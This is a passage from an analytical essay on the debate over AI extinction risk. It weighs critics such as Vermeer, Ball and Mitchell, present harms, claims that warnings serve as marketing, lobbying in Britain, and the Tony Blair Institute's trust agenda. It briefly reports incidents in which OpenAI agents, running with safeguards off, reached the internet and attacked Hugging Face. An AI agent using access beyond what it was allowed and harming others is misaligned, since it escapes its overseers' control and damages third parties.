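Many critics think the danger is too speculative to justify a campaign. Michael Vermeer studies the security risks of new technologies at the American research organisation RAND. He says predictions of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" than as forecasts, because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He and his colleagues studied how AI might help cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. All three required human action, and anyone attempting them would face major obstacles, but the researchers concluded that they could not rule extinction out.

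Philip Ball, a British science writer, makes a similar complaint about Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), he says that the number seems to have no basis and that journalists failed to ask how Hubinger reached it. Estimates do vary widely. According to New Humanist, the median estimate among AI experts in a 2023 survey was a 5% chance that superintelligence, if built, would kill or permanently disempower humanity within 100 years. Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10% within 30 years, and Yann LeCun thought AI less likely to cause it than an asteroid.

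Such disagreement is a good reason not to treat any of these numbers as a measurement, but it doesn't justify treating the chance as zero. Governments prepare for attacks and pandemics whose probability nobody can calculate precisely, though they usually have past cases to learn from.

Ball also disputes what the summer's incidents showed. He cites Melanie Mitchell, an American computer scientist, who says OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left its agents a route to the internet. The company could have stopped them at any time if its staff had been paying attention. That makes the attack on Hugging Face less like a machine uprising, but it is not very reassuring, because people who could stop a system but fail to watch it have passively lost control of it.

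The Persuasion article argues that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it, for example by producing vaccines against new viruses or helping to prevent an asteroid strike. Banning it might remove a defence against other disasters. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence reply that specialised AI could do much of this work. They may be right about vaccines, since specialised AI already helps scientists predict protein structures, but nobody knows which problems only a superintelligence could solve.

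#### Present harms

Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. His larger objection is that their warnings distract from present dangers that urgently need laws, such as fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright violations and deepfakes that undermine democracy. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, told Prospect's readers that regulators who concentrate on a "future fantasy" neglect the power that technology companies already have. Kate Devlin, professor of AI and society at King's College London, told Ball that posts like Coxon's always attract huge coverage because they touch primal fears.

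The Brookings article argues most directly about priorities, accepting that superintelligence might bring extreme risks but holding that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first. This is reasonable if they will have time to work on superintelligence later, but they may not if Coxon is right about the end of the decade. The order also matters less when the same law would help with both, as a law requiring incident reports and access to models might.

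Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that such warnings distract individuals, but this does not settle whether they distract institutions. The chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to ban superintelligence, yet the report the committee had produced by late 2026 was mostly about present harms to people's rights. However, one committee is weak evidence about ministers or research funders. Marcus, an American AI researcher, thinks the constant talk of the end of the world has already made the situation worse, though he considers many other AI risks real.

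#### Who gains from the warnings

Some critics suspect that AI companies benefit from warnings about their own products. Ball suggests that such alarm may help sell AI, since a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. In September's Public First poll, 49% of French respondents thought that AI company employees who warned of extinction were sincere, and 25% thought the warnings were a marketing ploy, according to Clubic. Among those aged 25 to 34, 34% suspected marketing.

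Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* gives the best reply to the claim that the warnings are marketing. They have led American politicians to call for hearings and pauses when OpenAI and Anthropic need to grow quickly to justify their valuations, which would make them "a massive failure" as marketing. Employees who speak out can gain book deals, podcast appearances and jobs with campaign groups, but this doesn't make them wrong. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic also warned of "existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus for investors. Companies list almost every possible risk in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is evidence of legal caution as much as of belief.

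Mistral, a French AI company, more specifically accuses rivals of using recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. It told the news agency AFP that some companies were arguing for regulations "designed to favour them", according to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later told CNBC that the American safety debate had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence", and that his company would not slow down, as Constantin reported in *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026).

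Mistral is right that large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams more easily than small ones can, so a costly licensing system could protect the market leaders. But a ban on superintelligence would hurt those leaders most, because they are closest to building it. Mistral's position also serves its interests, as a pause would stop it from catching up. It also admits that careless use of AI agents has done serious harm, and says running them safely requires proper monitoring and strict limits on what they can access. If negligence caused the incidents, that is a reason to make such precautions compulsory.

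The little that is known about AI companies' lobbying in Britain suggests that they aren't using fear of extinction to get favourable laws. The lobbying that MPs and their staff described to García Martínez was about AI's benefits. Published records list hundreds of meetings between ministers and the industry, but contain little about what companies asked for. MPs don't have to publish their own meetings, and Britain's official lobbying register covers consultants but not a company's own staff. The available records therefore show that the industry has far better access to ministers than ControlAI does, but not that it obtained any particular decision, including the abandonment of Labour's AI bill.

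#### Trust as the goal

The Tony Blair Institute and ControlAI want almost opposite things from public opinion. The institute's 2025 survey found that more Britons saw AI as an economic risk (38%) than as an opportunity (20%), and that lack of trust was the greatest barrier to using it. Jakob Mökander, the institute's director of science and technology policy, argued that Britain had little chance of competing with America and China in developing AI and should instead aim to lead in adopting it. He said this would be impossible without broad public trust, according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*.

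The institute made five proposals to the government:

- Give more people access to AI.
- Show what it can do in practice, for example by shortening NHS waiting lists.
- Track its benefits and publish the evidence.
- Regulate it responsibly.
- Run nationwide programmes to teach AI skills.

More than half of the people who had never used AI saw it as a risk, compared with a quarter of regular users. The institute assumes in its proposals that using AI builds trust, but the figures could also mean that people who already trusted AI were more willing to try it. The survey asked about the economy, so it doesn't show whether regular users worry less about extinction.

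Warnings about superintelligence could harm patients by leading them to refuse a safe cancer scan because AI would analyse it. Some Britons told Opinium they had cut back on AI after September's warnings, though nobody knows how many gave up something useful. Campaigners can limit this harm by saying clearly that they mean systems nobody has built yet, as ControlAI does in its statement when it praises specialised AI.

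The institute's aim is partly compatible with ControlAI's, because the institute also wants regulation that makes AI trustworthy. People fly partly because they trust the authorities that certify aircraft, and binding safety tests might also make them more willing to use AI. The two organisations would disagree more sharply about a model that promised large economic benefits but had not passed those tests. Mökander's strategy depends on British hospitals and businesses adopting the best models available, most of which will come from companies that say they are trying to build superintelligence.
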